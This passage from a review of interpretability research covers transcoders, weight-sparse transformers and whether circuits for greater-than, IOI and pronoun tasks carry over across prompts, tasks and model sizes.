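They then ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. The strongest connections to these features through head 9.1 came from MLP 0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

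For the three features that varied most, Dunefsky and colleagues plotted which years activate each feature and which years it makes more likely. Each feature activates most strongly on start years in a certain range, and makes years after that range more likely and years before it less likely. This suggests a simple account of MLP 10, in which a small set of features each covers part of the century.

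A single feature, like a single neuron, has a fixed cutoff. A feature that was active for start years in the thirties and favoured end years from 40 on would correctly favour 40 to 99 after 1737 but do nothing for 38 and 39. The model would need narrower features to get those right.

To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the *k* units in MLP 10 that varied most and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features gave a higher probability difference than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the difference, because that feature raises all years about equally. Without it, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching this took many more neurons.

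Two details make this result less impressive. The plotted scores all lie roughly between 0.65 and 0.85, even with MLP 10 removed, presumably because the other MLPs still favour later years. "Most of the performance" therefore includes much that MLP 10 doesn't contribute. The ranking may also have put the neurons at a disadvantage, since a neuron's activation can vary a great deal without affecting the prediction. Hanna and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the effect of patching them, and their top ten already formed a rough greater-than pattern.

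Later evidence also weakens the general case against using neurons as the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. That comparison doesn't settle which unit is better for MLP 10, but learned features are no longer the obvious choice over neurons.

### Features that write to several layers

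In an ordinary transcoder, each layer has its own features. Similar features often recur in neighbouring layers, which makes the resulting circuits long and repetitive. Researchers at Anthropic therefore introduced the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The imitation of MLP *m* is a sum over all the layers up to it:

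output(*m*) = Σ_{ℓ ≤ *m*} W_dec(ℓ → *m*) · *z*(ℓ)

with a constant added. All the layers train together.

The interpretability company Goodfire tried this on greater-than because the task has a known circuit that relies heavily on MLPs. The transcoder in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has 49,152 features per layer (589,824 in total) and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. On average, 79 features are active at a time. Its token accuracy is 59%, which is presumably how often the substitute's top prediction matches GPT-2 small's.

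A substitute that often disagrees with the model can't explain an individual prediction by itself. For each prompt, the method therefore adds back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, which makes the total correct. The graph shows these differences as "error nodes", which represent computation that the features missed. Goodfire doesn't report how much of the greater-than prediction passes through them.

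The graph is for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Many features start from the "11" and lead to the final position, with the densest group in the later layers, which matches the broad route that Hanna and colleagues found. Goodfire took the 16 features with the strongest connections to each of the ten most likely answers, then chose some of the clearest and most interesting to examine. To see how each one behaves for other start years, the researchers ran about 100 more prompts:

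| Feature | Start years that activate it | End years it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | little dependence on the year | above 12, especially above 60 |
| 407684 | little dependence on the year | above about 15 |
| 451291 | many, with gaps | mostly above 39 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | low years, with larger ones suppressed |
| 399423 | odd years | even years |
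| 456115 | no clear range | multiples of 5 |
| 475549 | mostly years ending in 1 | years ending in 2 |

The first two features resemble the MLP 10 neuron that raises later years regardless of the start year. Feature 461858 comes closer to a comparison, but only for a few start years. Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many similar features for other ranges.

Feature 402486 works against the task for most valid endings, yet it ranked 14th of 137. In ordinary text, the odd-to-even feature responds most strongly just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as at the "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites, with odd and even numbers as one case. The feature could help determine which later year the model names without helping it identify which years are later.

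The contexts where a feature is active and its effects on the logits can suggest different roles for it. Feature 425104 tends to be active before the larger years in a passage, which suggests a comparison. But its effects on the logits are nearly the same for every start year, so it can raise the logit for 62 even when the start year is 1790. Goodfire suggests this may be because the effects of a single feature leave out its interactions with others. The replication includes no interventions on the features, so it shows less about cause than the original patching did.

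Attention patterns are another gap. Goodfire largely followed Anthropic's method, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI point out doesn't fully explain them. The graph can show that information about "11" reaches the end of the sentence, but not why head 9.1 attends to that token.

### When the substitute takes a shortcut

Goodfire places feature 425104 in layer 8, which fits a numbering that runs through the layers in order. If the numbering does work that way, all nine features in the table come from layers 7 to 9, and none from MLP 10, which has a large direct effect on the prediction in the real model. This could be chance, because the features were a hand-picked sample. But a feature in layer 8 can write directly into the substitute's imitation of MLP 10, which would make a separate feature in layer 10 unnecessary.

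*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a two-layer network whose workings are known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer computes the two differences and the second combines them. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

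The transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer. Four features detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly, and four others handled the cases where a pair matched. In the actual network, removing the second layer's only neuron makes the network fail at the task.

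This happens because the training objective's sparsity penalty increases when another feature activates in a later layer, but increases little or not at all when an active feature writes to one more layer. A table that skips the intermediate step can therefore score better than one that correctly includes it.

The same researchers found signs of this in GPT-2 small. Layer 0 of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained together in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's larger Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the credit for a prediction went to the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas ordinary transcoders spread it fairly evenly across layers. The researchers call this indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

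Goodfire's narrow features are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small looks up a memorised table instead of comparing years. A feature that is active only for start year 11 looks like one row of a table, and Goodfire notes the resemblance to special-case lookups. But the toy experiment shows that a cross-layer transcoder can produce a table even when the network works in steps. The range features from Dunefsky and colleagues are somewhat more reliable, because an ordinary transcoder for MLP 10 has to reproduce that MLP's output from its input. It can still divide the work into pieces that the MLP doesn't use.

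One reader of the toy study argued that a wrong account of the steps matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the substitute on inputs outside its training set. The researchers replied that two different procedures can agree on every input, so good predictions wouldn't prove that the steps are right. Even this weaker test of predictions would be useful for greater-than, because nobody has yet used these features to predict a mistake by GPT-2 small and then confirmed that the model makes it.

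### Models trained with few connections

Another approach changes the model itself, so that no substitute is needed. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few places.

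Their circuits use much smaller parts than heads and MLPs. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single non-zero weight. They tested 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

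One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second as its value, to copy the type.
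3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark at the end of the string.

Across their tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced every node outside a circuit with its average activation over the training text, and the model could still do the task. Performance fell severely when they ablated only the circuit's nodes.

A third circuit test is more demanding because it uses prompts that played no part in the search. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and that a very long list would dilute it. Both changes led the unpruned model to make mistakes. Head 0.4 in the docstring model uses the same kind of dilution to signal position.

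Another of their circuits, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, has a close parallel in the docstring model. One head copies the name `current` onto the token `set()` that follows it. A later head uses the name to locate that token and copies the type from it. The docstring circuit likewise copies `size` onto `shape` and later uses `size` to locate `shape`. Gao and colleagues are less sure of the variable-type circuit than of the one for quotation marks.

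Even the simple circuit isn't fully separate from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, and the task uses nine of them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) therefore studies individual weights across all the training text instead of on one task.

### Does the task or the training make circuits diffuse?

Gao and colleagues also pruned an ordinary, dense model that predicted its training text about as well as a sparse one. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Because the tasks were the same, much of the size of ordinary circuits seems to come from normal training, which does not push models to keep separate functions in separate parts.

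The size of the greater-than circuit must come partly from the task itself. Choosing a quotation mark requires one distinction, which a single neuron can carry, whereas a sharp cutoff for every start year would take at least 97 neurons. A weight-sparse model might therefore learn a cleaner greater-than circuit than GPT-2 small has, but it couldn't make an exact comparison with only a dozen neurons. Pronouns are closer to the quotation-mark case because there are only two likely answers, although the model still has to link each name to a pronoun.

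Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. They then changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and carried the change over to a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark when the string had opened with a double one. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

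These results suggest that the two models share a usable signal for the type of quotation mark. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses that signal through the same circuit, and Gao and colleagues describe the bridges as preliminary. Nobody has built a bridge to GPT-2 small for any of the three 2023 tasks.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, raises a further objection to the small circuits in sparse models, which is that they may be unfaithful. Drori repeated the main experiments on simple stories, including a pronoun task with prompts such as "when Rita" followed by an action and then "she". Sparse models again had smaller circuits for pronouns and for a simplified IOI task, but the advantage mostly disappeared on a task about question marks.

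Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, even though the model had never learned the task. The real pronoun task took fewer nodes, about 10.

The real pronoun circuit was also misleading. In the full model, a head in layer 1 attends strongly from the end of the prompt to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. Spreading the attention does little harm because the remaining value channels respond almost only to names. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name. Checking attention patterns in unpatched runs, as Mathwin and Corlouer did, would have exposed this error.

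On the IOI task, Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can succeed on these prompts by using the gender of the right person or by choosing the opposite of the other person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits gave the right answer almost no probability. Those circuits were using the second rule, which the model can't have been relying on.

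Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also mostly set the removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. With averages, the pronoun circuit grew to about 100 nodes, and Drori thinks it may have been more faithful. Any estimate of how much ordinary training enlarges a circuit therefore also depends on the search method, and no one has yet measured the 16-fold difference with a method that rules out such shortcuts.

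## Whether the circuits carry over to other prompts, tasks and models

Drori's shortcut circuits worked on the prompts used to find them but failed on slightly different ones. Hanna and colleagues had already tested the greater-than circuit on different prompts in 2023. They found the circuit using sentences about how long something lasted, then tried it on other text in which a larger number should come next.

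### Other prompts for greater-than

The first three prompts keep the two-digit answers of the original task, and GPT-2 small handles all of them, with a probability difference of at least 69%. Hanna and colleagues tested the original circuit's faithfulness on each:

| Prompt | Share kept by the original circuit |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
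| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

On the number list, path patching showed that MLP 8 also depends on MLP 7, which depends on heads 7.11 and 6.1. Adding these three components raised the share to 90.3%. The model therefore uses the whole original circuit for the list, plus a few extra components whose role is unexplained.

Other prompts call for a smaller number or a specific one, or put the comparison in different words. GPT-2 small gets all of these wrong, but it uses the circuit on only some of them:

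| Prompt | Sensible answer | What the model favours | Greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | above YY | used |
| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | above YY | used |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | above YY | YY itself | not used |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | below YY | numbers on both sides of YY | not used |
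| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | often 04 | not used |

On the first two prompts, the circuit alone reproduces more than 90% of the model's behaviour, and patching its components improves the answers. These results are good evidence for the circuit because it explains a mistake the model makes as well as its successes. On the other three prompts, the model relies on different heads and MLPs.

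The greater-than circuit also operates on prompts that don't call for a comparison. Hanna and colleagues gave the model lists of random years from one century, so that any two digits could follow. After a short list, the model mostly chose numbers larger than the last one, and the same circuit produced this preference. The share of smaller numbers grew with the length of the list and reached about half in lists of 20 years.

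A simple rule for when the circuit operates is hard to find. The word "year" isn't required, because the circuit also works on prices and lists. Two numbers that begin with the same digits aren't enough, because "17YY is smaller than 17" has them but doesn't trigger the circuit. The attention heads' queries might explain when it operates, but they are the part of the circuit that Hanna and colleagues did not trace. The researchers describe these tests as mostly qualitative. Every prompt also has the same kind of two-digit answer, so the results don't show what the model does with numbers in other formats.

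### One task, several circuits

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests transfer between prompts more systematically. Its four tasks include IOI in GPT-2 small but not greater-than. Each task has variants that keep the rule but change the complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, an IOI prompt might mention three people instead of two, or use single letters instead of names.

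They used EAP-IG to find a separate circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and ran it on the prompts of another variant. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored below that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The 136 pairs of variants came out as follows:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
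| Matching items to boxes, two models | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition, one model | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences, three models | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred both ways. Six transferred in one direction and one in neither.

One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other, or that the two partly overlap. The greater-than results look like the first case. The original circuit does poorly on number lists. The circuit for number lists contains every part of the original circuit plus three more, so it should also handle sentences about wars, but Hanna and colleagues do not report testing it on them.

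The position of an item in the prompt can matter as much as the prompt's wording. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked which item is in which box, the circuit it uses for questions about the first item in the text had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. The docstring prompts have a fixed layout, so a similar test would show whether the docstring circuit also works for earlier or later arguments.

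Comparing edges is a poor substitute for running these tests. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so edge overlap did not separate the last two groups.

A single circuit can also combine unrelated mechanisms. The researchers searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on a half-and-half mixture of addition and box questions:

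| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit performs each task at least as well as the circuit made for that task. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both, while the other 2% are in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores might have assumed it carried out one algorithm. The greater-than circuit could also be a mild mixture, since Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for individual prompts change gradually with the start year.

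The paper's proposed remedy is to sort prompts by their edge scores before searching. Sorting separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits did not transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, it did not consistently produce more distinct circuits than a random split, so the method seems to detect only large differences.

### Shared heads in two tasks

Although wording can change the circuit for one task, two different tasks can still largely share a circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found this for IOI and a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. A typical Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then lists a green cup, a red book and a blue lamp and asks what colour the book is.

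The model seems to solve Colored Objects in much the same way as IOI. Duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, here the object in the question, and mover heads copy the answer. Colored Objects differs in using "content gatherer" heads, which collect information from the question and steer the mover heads towards the right colour, instead of the inhibition heads that steer them away from the repeated name in IOI.

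Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head are only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the other.

The docstring model has similar kinds of heads. All three tasks require the model to choose a word from the prompt and repeat it. Greater-than doesn't, and Merullo and colleagues note that its published circuit has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, though they did not compare the two directly. Zhang and colleagues later found evidence that head 10.7 affects both tasks, which may be an exception. The 78% figure covers only attention heads, because Merullo and colleagues patched paths between heads and let the MLPs recompute their outputs.

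GPT-2 medium is right on only 49.6% of the colour questions. It always names one of the three listed colours, so guessing would give 33%. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, which doesn't help the movers choose. Merullo and colleagues therefore made these heads, and the negative mover, divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours:

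| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to set where the heads attended, and the negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The effect of the inhibition heads on the mover heads is more informative. The researchers didn't change the mover heads directly, but these heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average direct contribution to the logits roughly tripled. This is how they should respond if inhibition works as it does in IOI. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore seems to be a reusable part of the model, even though the model fails to use it properly on this task.

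### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Two circuits can also overlap because some components are needed for almost every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that earlier studies of shared circuits did not rule this out. They compared six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each prompt, they used EAP-IG to select the top 10% of heads and MLPs. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They set the outputs of these components to zero and measured how far accuracy fell, then did the same with the circuits for the other five tasks. They also repeated the whole procedure with individual MLP neurons:

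| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs are stable from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary greatly between prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani tested in one model, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more stable.

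Circuits differed more between search methods than between tasks. Circuits found with EAP-IG for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while those found with EAP-IG and another attribution method for the same task had an index of only 0.23.

Most of the shared components are MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, so it may be inactive. Addition was the clearest exception to the general pattern. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's circuit lowered accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

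This is a serious problem for any argument that relies on shared MLPs, such as the early MLPs found in both the greater-than and pronoun circuits. It matters less for Merullo and colleagues, because the overlap they found consists entirely of attention heads, and they also showed by intervention that two groups of heads interact as expected. Li and Subramani did not repeat that experiment.

In the greater-than task, different start years can rely on different neurons in MLP 10 while the MLP as a whole performs the same step, so the low stability of neurons is also less of a problem than it might seem.

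### Through training and across model sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks through the training of the Pythia models, namely greater-than, gendered pronouns, IOI and subject–verb agreement. Pythia's developers trained models of several sizes on the same data and saved 154 copies of each, from the untrained model to the end of training at 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues measured behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. In each saved copy of these smaller models, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

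They did not study every task in the same depth:

| Task | Performance | Circuit's components and size | Types of head | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Greater-than | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gendered pronouns | yes | yes | no | no |

Models of different sizes learned the tasks after seeing similar amounts of text. Most developed induction heads after about 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than behaviour appeared immediately afterwards. Increasing model size beyond 160 million parameters for greater-than, or 70 million for pronouns, did not make models learn any sooner.

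The heads performing these functions changed during training, while performance stayed steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to perform it.

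To find out whether the IOI *algorithm* had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three connections with path patching:

- from name movers and copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of repeated words, to the output
- from S-inhibition heads to the name movers
- from induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads

For each connection, they calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type, whichever heads those were at that point in training. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first connection. None of the shares shifted sharply when heads changed roles. The algorithm therefore stayed largely the same through training and across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though unclassified heads accounted for a sizeable part of the effect at some connections.

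The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its IOI circuit, while larger ones did. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 small they made the right name less likely.

For greater-than, the evidence covers only attention heads. Tigges and colleagues did not examine whether Pythia's MLPs together compute the comparison, as GPT-2 small's do. Pythia might split the computation differently between heads and MLPs, because a successor head that makes "33" more likely after reading "32" already favours a valid end year. In GPT-2 small's circuit, the heads mostly make the start year itself more likely, and the MLPs do the comparison.

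It is unknown whether the pronoun circuit's route through "is" exists in Pythia. The circuit's components could still change considerably late in training. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation of 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and 0.6 for pronouns. A circuit found in a small model is therefore likely to lack some of the components in a larger model's circuit.

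All the Pythia models share their training data and general design, which may explain some of the consistency. The GPT-2 results from He and colleagues are similar with respect to heads, since even models that differed only in random seed relied on different sets of heads for IOI.

### Stereotypes and facts in larger models

Two studies from 2026 examine pronouns in models much larger than GPT-2 small. Veloso and Schütze built the GKnow benchmark to separate factual gender, as in "woman" and "she", from stereotypes, as in "nurse" and "she". Each prompt combines a gender cue with something to predict. For example, the model has to predict a pronoun from a name in "Mary is nice, isn't" and a gender from a stereotype in "The nurse identifies as". They used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts to study Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

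They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each type of prompt. Then they tried each circuit on the other types. For pronouns in Llama, the faithfulness scores were:

| Prompts | Circuit found on names | Circuit found on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Stereotypes | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The stereotype circuit works as well on names as the name circuit does, but the name circuit works less well on stereotypes. Transfer was also uneven for most pairs of variants in the tests described earlier.

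The overlap between circuits depends heavily on what the model has to output. In Llama, the name and stereotype circuits for pronouns had a Jaccard index of 0.40 for edges. The stereotype circuits for pronouns and for gender words had an index of only 0.11, although the model starts from the same kind of information in both. Much of a pronoun circuit may therefore be involved in producing a pronoun rather than working out a gender, which fits Nanda's guess that much of the original circuit is not specific to gender.

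Veloso and Schütze also tested whether stereotypes can be removed separately. They identified the 50 neurons in Llama that contributed most to predicting gender from stereotypes and set their activations to zero. These are the average probabilities before and after:

| Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
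| Factual | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |

On the stereotyped prompts, probability moved to neutral words such as "they", as desired, but on the factual prompts the model became more likely to choose the wrong gender. Removing only the top ten neurons did less harm on the factual prompts but also reduced stereotyping much less. Chintam and colleagues tried to reduce bias in GPT-2 small by retraining selected heads. This could have had a similar side effect, which the two bias benchmarks they used might not have revealed.

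### Three influences on one pronoun

Ordinary text often contains several people and several pronouns. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, study whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person after the text has mentioned someone else. Suppose a technician goes by "they", and the next sentence is about a customer who goes by "she". The model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. There are three ways it might do so:

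| Mechanism | What determines the pronoun | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | the pronoun given for the technician | "they" (right) |
| Recency | the last pronoun in the text | "she" |
| Stereotype | the usual association with the occupation | "he" |

People almost never get this wrong, but earlier work found that adding a single sentence about another person lowered language models' accuracy by 34%.

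Trinley and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the residual stream that carry a particular piece of information, instead of starting with a search for heads and edges. The method learns these directions by copying them from one prompt into another and checking whether the model's prediction changes as hypothesized. For example, copying the directions for group binding from a prompt whose technician goes by "she" should change the prediction from "they" to "she". The score is the fraction of cases in which the expected change occurs.

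They applied the method to six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found directions for all three mechanisms in each. These are the best scores in three of the models:

| Model | Group binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

These scores come from mixed prompts, on which two mechanisms can predict the same pronoun. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three sets of 14,400 examples, each meant to isolate one mechanism, and tested every set of directions on all three. Recency was clearly distinct from the other two. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency directions scored 0.99 on the recency examples, 0.12 on the group-binding examples and 0.00 on the stereotype examples. Group binding and stereotype were much harder to separate. On the group-binding examples, Gemma's stereotype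 directions scored 0.70 and its group-binding directions only 0.51.

An analysis of attention heads found a similar division. Group binding and stereotypes share a route through a few heads, which retrieve an occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Recency works through many heads that repeat the pronoun as a word. The first route resembles Veloso and Schütze's finding that information from the text and associations from training use many of the same components.

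A weighted mixture of the three mechanisms accounted for 91% to 99.5% of predictions across ten models with up to 72 billion parameters. This does not confirm the directions found earlier, because Trinley and colleagues copied the entire residual stream at one layer to fit the mixture, which moves everything the model has stored at that position. The result supports the idea that three influences compete more than it supports any claim about where each one is in the model.

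The 2023 pronoun circuit can describe only part of this competition, because its prompt, "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", mentions one person and contains no earlier pronoun. The model has no pronoun to bind to Dave or repeat, so it must rely on what it learned about the name. To find out how this interacts with binding and repetition, researchers would have to add a sentence that gives Dave a pronoun and another about someone else, then trace the circuit again.
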